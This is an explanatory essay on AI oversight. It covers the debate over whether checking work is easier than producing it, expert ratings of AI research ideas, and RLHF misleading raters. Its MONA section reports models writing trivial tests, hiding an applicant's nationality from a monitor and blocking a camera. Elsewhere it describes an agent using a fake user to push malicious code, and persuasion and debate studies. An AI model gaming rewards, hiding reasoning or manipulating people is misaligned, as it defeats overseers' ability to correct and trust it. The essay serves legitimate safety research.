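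Christiano did not reply to the 2024 post, but several people who share his view did. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, said it misdescribed Christiano, who doesn't believe checking is generally easy and considers it hard to judge whether someone is good at their job. Another commenter said Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is that checking is easier than producing. Most people, for example, can tell that a bottle doesn't leak but could not make one. A refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if noticing the faults would take more effort than building a better refrigerator from scratch.

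This is a fair defence of the claim as Christiano stated it, but it makes the claim less useful for oversight. Suppose a task takes 10,000 hours of expert work and checking it takes 1,000. Checking is ten times easier, but a reviewer who has only an afternoon, or who isn't an expert, still can't do it. An evaluator needs enough skill and time to check the work, however hard it was to produce.

### Producers who want to fool the checker

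In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. Kempe's method frees up a colour by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. In one case it needs two swaps, and although each works alone, the first can change the chain that the second depends on. Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps together gave neighbouring countries the same colour.

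A commenter cited Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem against Christiano. The example shows that experts can miss a subtle error for years, even in a field where every step of the argument is on the page. It also supports part of Christiano's case, because although finding the flaw took eleven years, anyone could then confirm it in minutes by colouring the map Heawood drew. But Kempe made the error by accident, so he had not tried to hide it as a dishonest producer might.

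An adversarial producer would choose the flaw and where to put it. Christiano accepts that this gives the producer an advantage, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one weakness while a defender has to examine everything, but he thinks the advantage has limits. He says that a person who tries as hard as possible to make something others will *think* is a useful chip for AI will usually end up making a useful chip. Making one that only looks useful is possible, but apparently much harder than making a real one. If someone then explains why the chip is no good, following the explanation is much easier than building the fake was.

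The argument that checking is easier than producing is persuasive when the fault is that the product doesn't work. A buyer can run a chip, and a fake will be slow or give wrong answers. The argument is less persuasive when the product works but also does something else. A saboteur can build a good chip with an added circuit that leaks its owner's data, and it will pass every test of usefulness. Yudkowsky mostly fears this second kind of fault in AI plans, where a plan does what people asked for but also has an effect they didn't ask about.

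Wentworth said he would look for examples of software flaws that people can't confirm even after someone points them out in the obfuscated C contest, whose entrants write deliberately unreadable programs. Christiano had looked at some results from a different competition, the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He said he had never seen an attack that took a lot of time or expertise to recognise as plausible, and asked for examples.

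Wentworth thought the lack of examples proved little. If a flaw is so subtle that people can't follow the explanation, they also won't recognise it as an example. He thought the unreliability of juries suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has correctly pointed out a flaw in another's case. Another commenter doubted this, since jurors may instead misunderstand or ignore the court's instructions. Christiano answered that in software nobody needs to follow the explanation. If Alice says a program has a security hole and Bob can't understand why, she can settle it by breaking in. That answer is strong for software, but Alice can't do the same with a flaw in a plan that nobody has carried out, unless she can build a test that resembles real conditions closely enough.

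### How reliable checking has to be

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many errors people can tolerate. Wentworth argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that under the same rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He said people need only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud to delegate work to an AI.

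Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance of catching each fraudulent piece of work, independently of the rest. If an AI submits 20 fraudulent pieces, the reviewers have a 99% chance of catching at least one, and they then know not to trust that AI. For ordinary research, where a few bad results do limited damage, that may be good enough. But each fraudulent piece has an 80% chance of getting through, so if a single one would cause an irreversible disaster, the same reviewers offer very little protection.

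Wentworth accepts that people can hand over work whose important properties are easy to check. For a dangerous AI system, he says, a single necessary property that people can't check is enough to rule out handing over the work. The properties he suggests are whether the system is deceiving its overseers, whether it is building another AI, and whether its ideas of "human" and "dead" would match ours in new circumstances. A commenter who disagreed replied that some forms of deception are easy to catch, and that developers who catch them learn that their training method tends to produce deception and can stop or change it before subtler forms appear. Another commenter was less confident, comparing this to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which looked like an excellent investment to professionals until the day it collapsed.

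Wentworth has shown that checking is not always easier than producing, and that it is likely to be harder for claims of complete safety, but not that evaluators have to accept such claims, since they can often demand clearer work. Christiano has good evidence that checking is the easier task when people can run experiments, and that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone finds it, but his examples don't show that someone will find it in time, or that a person who can only read a plan can tell whether it will work.

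Christiano suggested replacing the argument with measurements. In a field where the true answer eventually becomes known, researchers could record whether people need one, ten or a hundred hours to notice a problem, and how much expertise they need. Wentworth agrees that his own view is testable, but says testing it would take a lot of work because it makes weak predictions about many things, each of which needs a separate investigation.

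## Experts rating AI research proposals before and after execution

Christiano suggested measuring how well people check work, which requires a field where the true answer eventually becomes known. Machine-learning research is one such field because researchers can run a proposed experiment and see whether it works. In two linked studies by a Stanford University group, experts first rated AI-written proposals. Researchers then carried out some of them, and reviewers rated the results.

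### The ratings on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 each wrote a proposal for a new prompting technique (a way of instructing a language model) on one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were not duplicates, and ranked them by comparing pairs. Si also put together a second set of the AI proposals he liked best.

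A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The 79 reviewers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, produced 298 blind reviews with scores from 1 to 10. The ideas the system ranked highest averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a difference that was significant in three statistical tests. The AI ideas scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness and slightly lower for feasibility, but both differences could have been due to chance. The human ideas were probably not their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot.

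The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with that sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66% of the time at one large AI conference and about 72% at another. Reviewers' overall scores for the ideas correlated strongly with their ratings of excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with their ratings of feasibility (0.10).

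### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. The team gave each researcher a random idea from their preferred topics, without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen researchers got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper on their experiments. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

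| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets of scores really changed by the same amount.

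Reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution, and lower on every measure afterwards. The human ideas' lead after execution is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It becomes significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. Neither group did well on the overall scale, where 6 meant a paper just good enough for a major conference and 3 meant a clear rejection.

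One of the AI ideas, "Differential Confidence Mapping", was meant to stop language models from being overconfident. The model would pick, from each pair of questions, the one it was more confident of answering correctly. Software would combine many of these comparisons into a map, then use the map to correct the model's stated confidence on new questions. Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

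The researcher who carried out the idea tested it on GPT-4o against two standard methods. With its best setting, the new method got 81.4% of answers right, the same as the simpler standard method and slightly less than the other. Its confidence scores were about as accurate as the simpler method's. It was better at identifying which answers to trust, scoring 0.8 against 0.5 and 0.7, but a small change to one setting lowered its score to 0.6. Reviewers of the finished paper still found the idea novel, scoring it 6.3 for novelty, but gave it 2.3 both for effectiveness and overall.

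Experts could also be too pessimistic. One human proposal used a group of cooperating models to make a chatbot act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. Its effectiveness score rose from 4.0 before execution to 7.0 after.

### What the larger fall shows

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea's worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". But they made the same assumption about the human proposals, whose average effectiveness score hardly changed after execution. They overrated the AI proposals by nearly two points on average.

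One likely reason is that researchers drop many ideas they expect to fail before writing them down, so a competent human proposal is some evidence that an experienced person thought it would work. An equally polished AI proposal is weaker evidence of that. The AI system also filtered its ideas, but its developers chose the ranking method for its ability to tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones. Selecting for likely approval can inflate scores, as in the earlier example of a search through 1,000 plans.

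Within each group, the ratings before execution also barely predicted which ideas would score well afterward. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be from about −0.5 to 0.3, so the ratings may contain some information, but probably not much.

### Other explanations for the fall

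Some of the fall is probably regression towards the mean. An idea that gets a high rating partly by luck will usually get a lower one next time, even if the idea hasn't changed. The AI ideas that researchers carried out started at 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas they carried out started at 4.83, while all the human ideas averaged 5.10. If both differences were pure luck, the fairer starting points are 5.5 and 5.1, which gives a fall of 1.4 for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones. The gap between the two falls then shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.1, so luck could explain about two-fifths of it. The same correction makes almost no difference for novelty.

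The researchers also made about three changes per project to the ideas as they worked, in both groups. Si and colleagues checked that these changes affected only experimental details, such as which data to use. One AI proposal had relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others had called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. That could have hurt the AI ideas unfairly, but the drops in their scores are slightly larger with those six left out. The researchers spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones, an average of 94 hours against 113, but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original proposals.

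The reviewers' scores are an imperfect ground truth. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a point after execution, although carrying out an idea does not make it less original. Disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous on every measure, or a finished paper may have made it easier to see how closely an idea resembled earlier work. The effectiveness score is more trustworthy because reviewers could base it on measured results.

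Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which had performed better. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about chance. The most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised this only to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave a tool for searching older papers scored 64.4%. The pairs were deliberately hard, and choosing between two publishable methods is harder than spotting a hopeless one. But because this study didn't use reviewers' scores, its result makes it less likely that the weak correlations in the execution study came only from noisy reviews.

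All the AI proposals came from a model released in June 2024, so the size of the drop in ratings after execution may not apply to the far better models that now exist. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that several models' ideas still covered a narrower range than published human work, and that too many of them connected or combined existing approaches, but it did not test whether the ideas worked. Better models may propose better experiments, but they may also write more convincing proposals. A new model also does not fix the weak link between ratings and results, because that is a finding about human reviewers.

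### Running the ideas instead of rating them

In 2024, the Stanford group also tried having an AI agent carry out ideas, but found the results misleading because the agent often skipped or altered steps. By 2026, this approach had become practical. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which models propose ideas and write the code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the experiments. They gave it two tasks: improving a small model's accuracy at mathematics and reducing the time needed to train another small model to a set standard.

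Their first method was an evolutionary search. The system ran 50 or 80 ideas at a time and showed the results to the model, which then combined ideas that had beaten the starting point and proposed new ones for the next batch. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. Training time on the other task fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was about 2.1 minutes.

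On the mathematics task, the average idea scored between 44% and 49%, depending on the model and the type of idea, which was usually lower than the score with no change at all. The search succeeded because it could try hundreds of ideas and keep the few that worked, without anyone having to recognise them in advance.

The second method was reinforcement learning, with the experimental result as the reward. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 25% to 34%, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the training-speed task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 by the end. Complicated ideas more often crashed and received no reward, so the model learned to propose ideas that were likely to run.

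Execution therefore has its own bias, because it tests the implementation along with the idea. *IdeaScientist* (2026) makes the same criticism. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. The choice of model matters less for ideas that run properly. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two newer models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with both models.

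People also have to make sure that the experiment measures the right thing. While Si and colleagues were developing the training-speed task, models several times changed the code in ways that let the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. This raised the small model's score without making it better at prediction. The researchers then fixed the test so that the small model could see only earlier words. They had to understand the trick to block it, but they did not have to judge each idea.

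### When a trial run is good enough

Running a plan is a good test when the result comes quickly, the result measures what people care about, and failure does little harm. Experiments on small models usually meet all three conditions. For example, a bad idea in the training-speed search wasted 25 minutes of computing.

Cost rules out many other trials. In the earlier studies, reviewing a proposal took about 32 minutes, and carrying one out took around 200 times as long. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time and roughly $114,000 in pay, not counting computing and reviews. Even automated trials can be expensive. In the reinforcement learning on training speed, each batch of 128 ideas needed 1,024 GPUs.

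Another approach, which requires fewer experiments, is to predict the results and run only the most promising ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked five current models to predict the effects of 269 machine-learning ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether an idea would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. The team estimated that running only the model's top-ranked idea would give about 70% of the benefit of the best idea. But the model's accuracy varied greatly between tasks, and the team concluded that predictions can help researchers decide which ideas to run but cannot replace running them.

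For plans that take years to show results, *HindSight* (2026) instead gives a model only the research published before a cutoff date and compares its ideas with what scientists published afterwards. This method is fast, but it misses good ideas that nobody pursued and can't help someone decide whether to approve a plan today.

If a plan could fail irreversibly, people can test it only on a smaller scale or in a simulation, and then they have to judge whether the trial resembles the real thing. Si and colleagues warn that even their best training methods may not work on larger models or other data. Wrongly assuming that those results carry over would waste computing time, but the same mistake with new control software for a power grid could cause a blackout.

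## Training AI on human approval of answers and plans

The Stanford group's AI was not trained to please the particular reviewers who scored its proposals, but RLHF trains a model to please its raters. It therefore reinforces whatever they approve, including errors they miss. Raters may then become less accurate, because the errors that remain after training are the ones they are worst at catching.

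### Wrong answers that raters accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge small language models before and after training on human approval. They used two tasks for which the team knew the right answers.

In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could look at the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

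The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on this same task and one that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to build a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

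| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters accepted about 30 of every 100 wrong programs before training and 48 after. Wen and colleagues calculated this false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. On the reading task with the first reward model, 58.5% of raters' verdicts were wrong after training, compared with 50% for random guessing.

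The raters were still trying when they judged the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong outputs misled raters far less often. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that flaws in the original rewards had led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

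### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the reading result. During training, the program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 500 each. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the short and full versions, and it classified 86–88% of the short ones as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. As a result, the AI could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right. When the critics repeated the original training, each of their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

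Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena case with whole passages, a newer model and a prompt that made it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again, the newer model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the cuts do not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part of the study with human raters.

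Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that many companies cut long inputs because they lack computing power. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Their paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice. The programming result is more robust, because although the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of that effect.

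The reading experiment is weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but it shows what can happen when an evaluator cannot check answers. If nothing in the reward depends on the truth, training can only make answers sound more true. An evaluator is partly in that position when she rates a plan that relies on facts she doesn't know. The critics' rerun is encouraging for cases where the evaluator can check. When the model and the reward model both had access to the facts, training on approval taught the model to answer correctly.

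The critics also accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions. The wider problem is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports that recent leading models do this, so the problem is not confined to small models. Developers can add an automated monitor that penalizes the cheating it detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to make errors that raters missed.

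### Rewarding steps instead of results

Wen and colleagues' raters judged one answer at a time. An agent that works in several steps can also raise its score by using an early step to make a later one easier to pass. Shah's example was an AI that writes easy tests for its own code. His team's remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) set out the theory and the first experiments in *MONA*.

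Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that it expects to follow:

credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with a forecast:

credit = r₁ + A₁

A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what actually follows.

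Suppose a grader checks only that each test is correct, and gives 0.9 to both a set of thorough tests and a set of easy ones. The agent's code then scores 0.4 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 1.3 and the easy ones with 1.9, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits each set with 0.9 plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Training then favors the thorough tests if the overseer expects them to be more useful, and favors neither set if she has no opinion.

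Farquhar and colleagues prove that when an agent trained with MONA chooses a step, it has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for that step, but not anything later. The agent may be able to set up a later trick, but training gives it no reason to do so. It can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to encourage reward hacking over several steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they credited each step.

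In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the good tests.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The team had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality,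 the rewrite made the English applicant's finances sound worse than the Welsh applicant's. When the team changed the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

The ordinary model hid its use of nationality even without pressure from a monitor. In one run, the team had accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. *MONA three month later*, an update from the team, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. A reviewer who reads a model's written reasoning could therefore miss a factor that decides the outcome, even if nobody trained the model to conceal it.

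The third setting was a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the game was supposed to end when the camera detected the first one going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also removed the camera trick from an agent that started training already using it.

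These results show that the method can work, but they don't show how well it would work on a large project. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In early versions of the programming task, the model seldom tried to cheat, and it learned safe behaviour under both methods. The final version told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

### Plans that the overseer cannot follow

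MONA works only if the overseer's forecast doesn't depend on the real result. In one variant of the loan task, the team based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy, and reward hacking returned.

The overseer therefore has to judge a step by whether it makes sense to her. The Stanford reviewers judged research proposals in much the same way, and their ratings barely predicted the results. Running the idea is a better test, but MONA deliberately excludes it for anything beyond the present step. The overseer's job is still easier than the reviewers' if the steps are small. On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the forecasts and could still get good performance without the camera trick, though with large errors they had to use a longer horizon in training.

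An agent trained this way can become better than its overseer, because she may recognise a good step that she would never have thought of, and many such steps could add up to work far better than her own. But the agent can surpass her only through steps she recognises as good. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn a move like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder.

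The overseer could get her forecasts from someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. The agent could then learn more plans. But traders in the loan example might notice that the rewritten application reveals the nationality and bet on a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing why the forecast was favourable.

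Developers therefore face a choice between two kinds of mistake:

| Kind of plan | Does rewarding outcomes teach it? | Does rewarding approval teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good, and the overseer can see why | Yes | Yes |
| Good, but the overseer cannot see why | Yes | No |
| Harmful but high-scoring, with steps that make no sense to the overseer | Yes | No |
| Harmful but high-scoring, with steps that look good to the overseer | Yes | Yes |
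| Looks good to the overseer but gets poor results | No | Yes |

In Go, the score measures exactly what the players want, so a high-scoring plan can't be harmful and rewarding outcomes is clearly better. But if a company rewards an agent for profit and the agent finds a profitable plan that nobody understands, the people in charge may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or fraudulent. Giving up the brilliant plans is worthwhile if the harmful ones could do enough damage. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues suggested MONA for cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose failures did limited harm.

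MONA also offers no protection when a single step is harmful but looks good, and a complete plan that an AI submits for approval is a single step. The team's update describes RLHF as roughly the fully short-sighted version of MONA, so MONA does not prevent the kind of errors that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable damage by itself. They acknowledge that this could severely restrict a very capable AI.

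### How easily people can be persuaded

The protection that human approval gives therefore depends on how well people resist a persuasive case for a bad step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The models shifted people's opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash bonuses. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

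The models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the team limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. People could hardly tell which claims were false. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

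The participants were discussing politics or charity, not grading an AI's work, and nobody paid them to look for errors. The models had also been instructed to persuade, whereas an AI's explanation of a plan might be meant to inform. Professional evaluators would probably do better, especially if they required a short argument and checked each claim in it, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, because an evaluator's approval usually takes effect soon after she reads the plan.

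Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions and people can no longer stop them. Field paraphrases him as saying that training rewards models for high scores, not for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project and used a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the agent's request was reasonable.

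Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to be looking for. This is compatible with his 2022 view that checking work is easier than producing it, because a check that works well on ordinary mistakes can still fail once training rewards a model for passing it.

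Christiano's forecasts are one expert's judgment, given as rough odds. In an interview later that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

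## Judges helped by AI critics and debaters

Christiano and Leike expect people to use AI critics, which might catch the wrong but persuasive outputs that training on approval can produce. In several experiments, this kind of help made people more accurate, usually by a modest amount, and in others it made no difference.

### Four kinds of help and how to test them

Researchers have studied four main designs:

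- A critic reads an output and points out possible flaws, and the judge decides whether each one is real.
- In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, and the judge can ask it questions.
- In debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.
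- In partitioned supervision, specialists each judge only the part of a problem that falls within their own field.

To test any of these methods, the experimenter must know the right answer and the judge must not. Sandwiching does this by choosing judges who know less than the experts who wrote the questions. Other experimenters let the debaters read a passage the judge can't see, or replace the human judge with a weaker AI.

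Consultancy is the usual baseline because it resembles ordinary RLHF, where one system makes its case and a person approves or rejects it. Experimenters normally tell the adviser which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it thinks is right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat.

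### Critics for code and court papers

For its 2024 work on critics, OpenAI had contractors hide bugs in programs and describe each one. It then trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write such descriptions. CriticGPT caught more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone. Planting the bugs let the researchers check reviews against known errors, although contractors can plant only bugs they can think of.

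*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a similar kind of help on court papers. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check that a request for one meets a list of legal requirements. Across 204 paired cases, reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the documents were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than reviewers without it. The setting favours AI help because each requirement is a narrow question and the evidence is in the file.

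### A debate narrowed to one fact

Debate is meant for outputs that are too large for the judge to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how it could work when one AI, here called Alice, submits a large change to a company's software and another, Bob, reviews it. Suppose the change includes a function that awards loyalty points to customers:

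1. Bob claims that an order worth 2.5 points earns the customer 2 points, although the company's rules say 3.
2. Alice goes through the function line by line and argues that it returns 3.
3. Bob disputes one line, which calls a standard rounding function. He says that this function turns 2.5 into 2.
4. Alice cites the documentation, which says that halves round up.
5. Bob replies that the documentation describes a newer version than the one on the company's servers.

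The judge looks up which version the servers run and reads one line of its documentation. She can now tell who is right without reading the rest of the change, which might be thousands of lines long.

If Bob is right, the judge learns that the change contains a bug. If Alice is right, the judge learns only that this objection fails, and still depends on Bob to find and report any other serious bug.

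The debate also has to end in a claim the judge can check. A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about software by checking a version number, but a dispute about a business plan may depend on how a competitor will react next year, which the judge can't yet check.

### What happened when people judged debates

Two 2024 studies showed that the benefit of debate depends on the set-up. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. More capable single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often, even when the advisers were defending the wrong answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.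 The results may differ because debaters with a hidden text can give the judge information that is otherwise unavailable.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technical developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded research. The team chose 507 non-experts so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Each person picked a statement, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then picked again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

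| Judges and type of help | Correct before → after |
|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% → 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3% → 47.5% |

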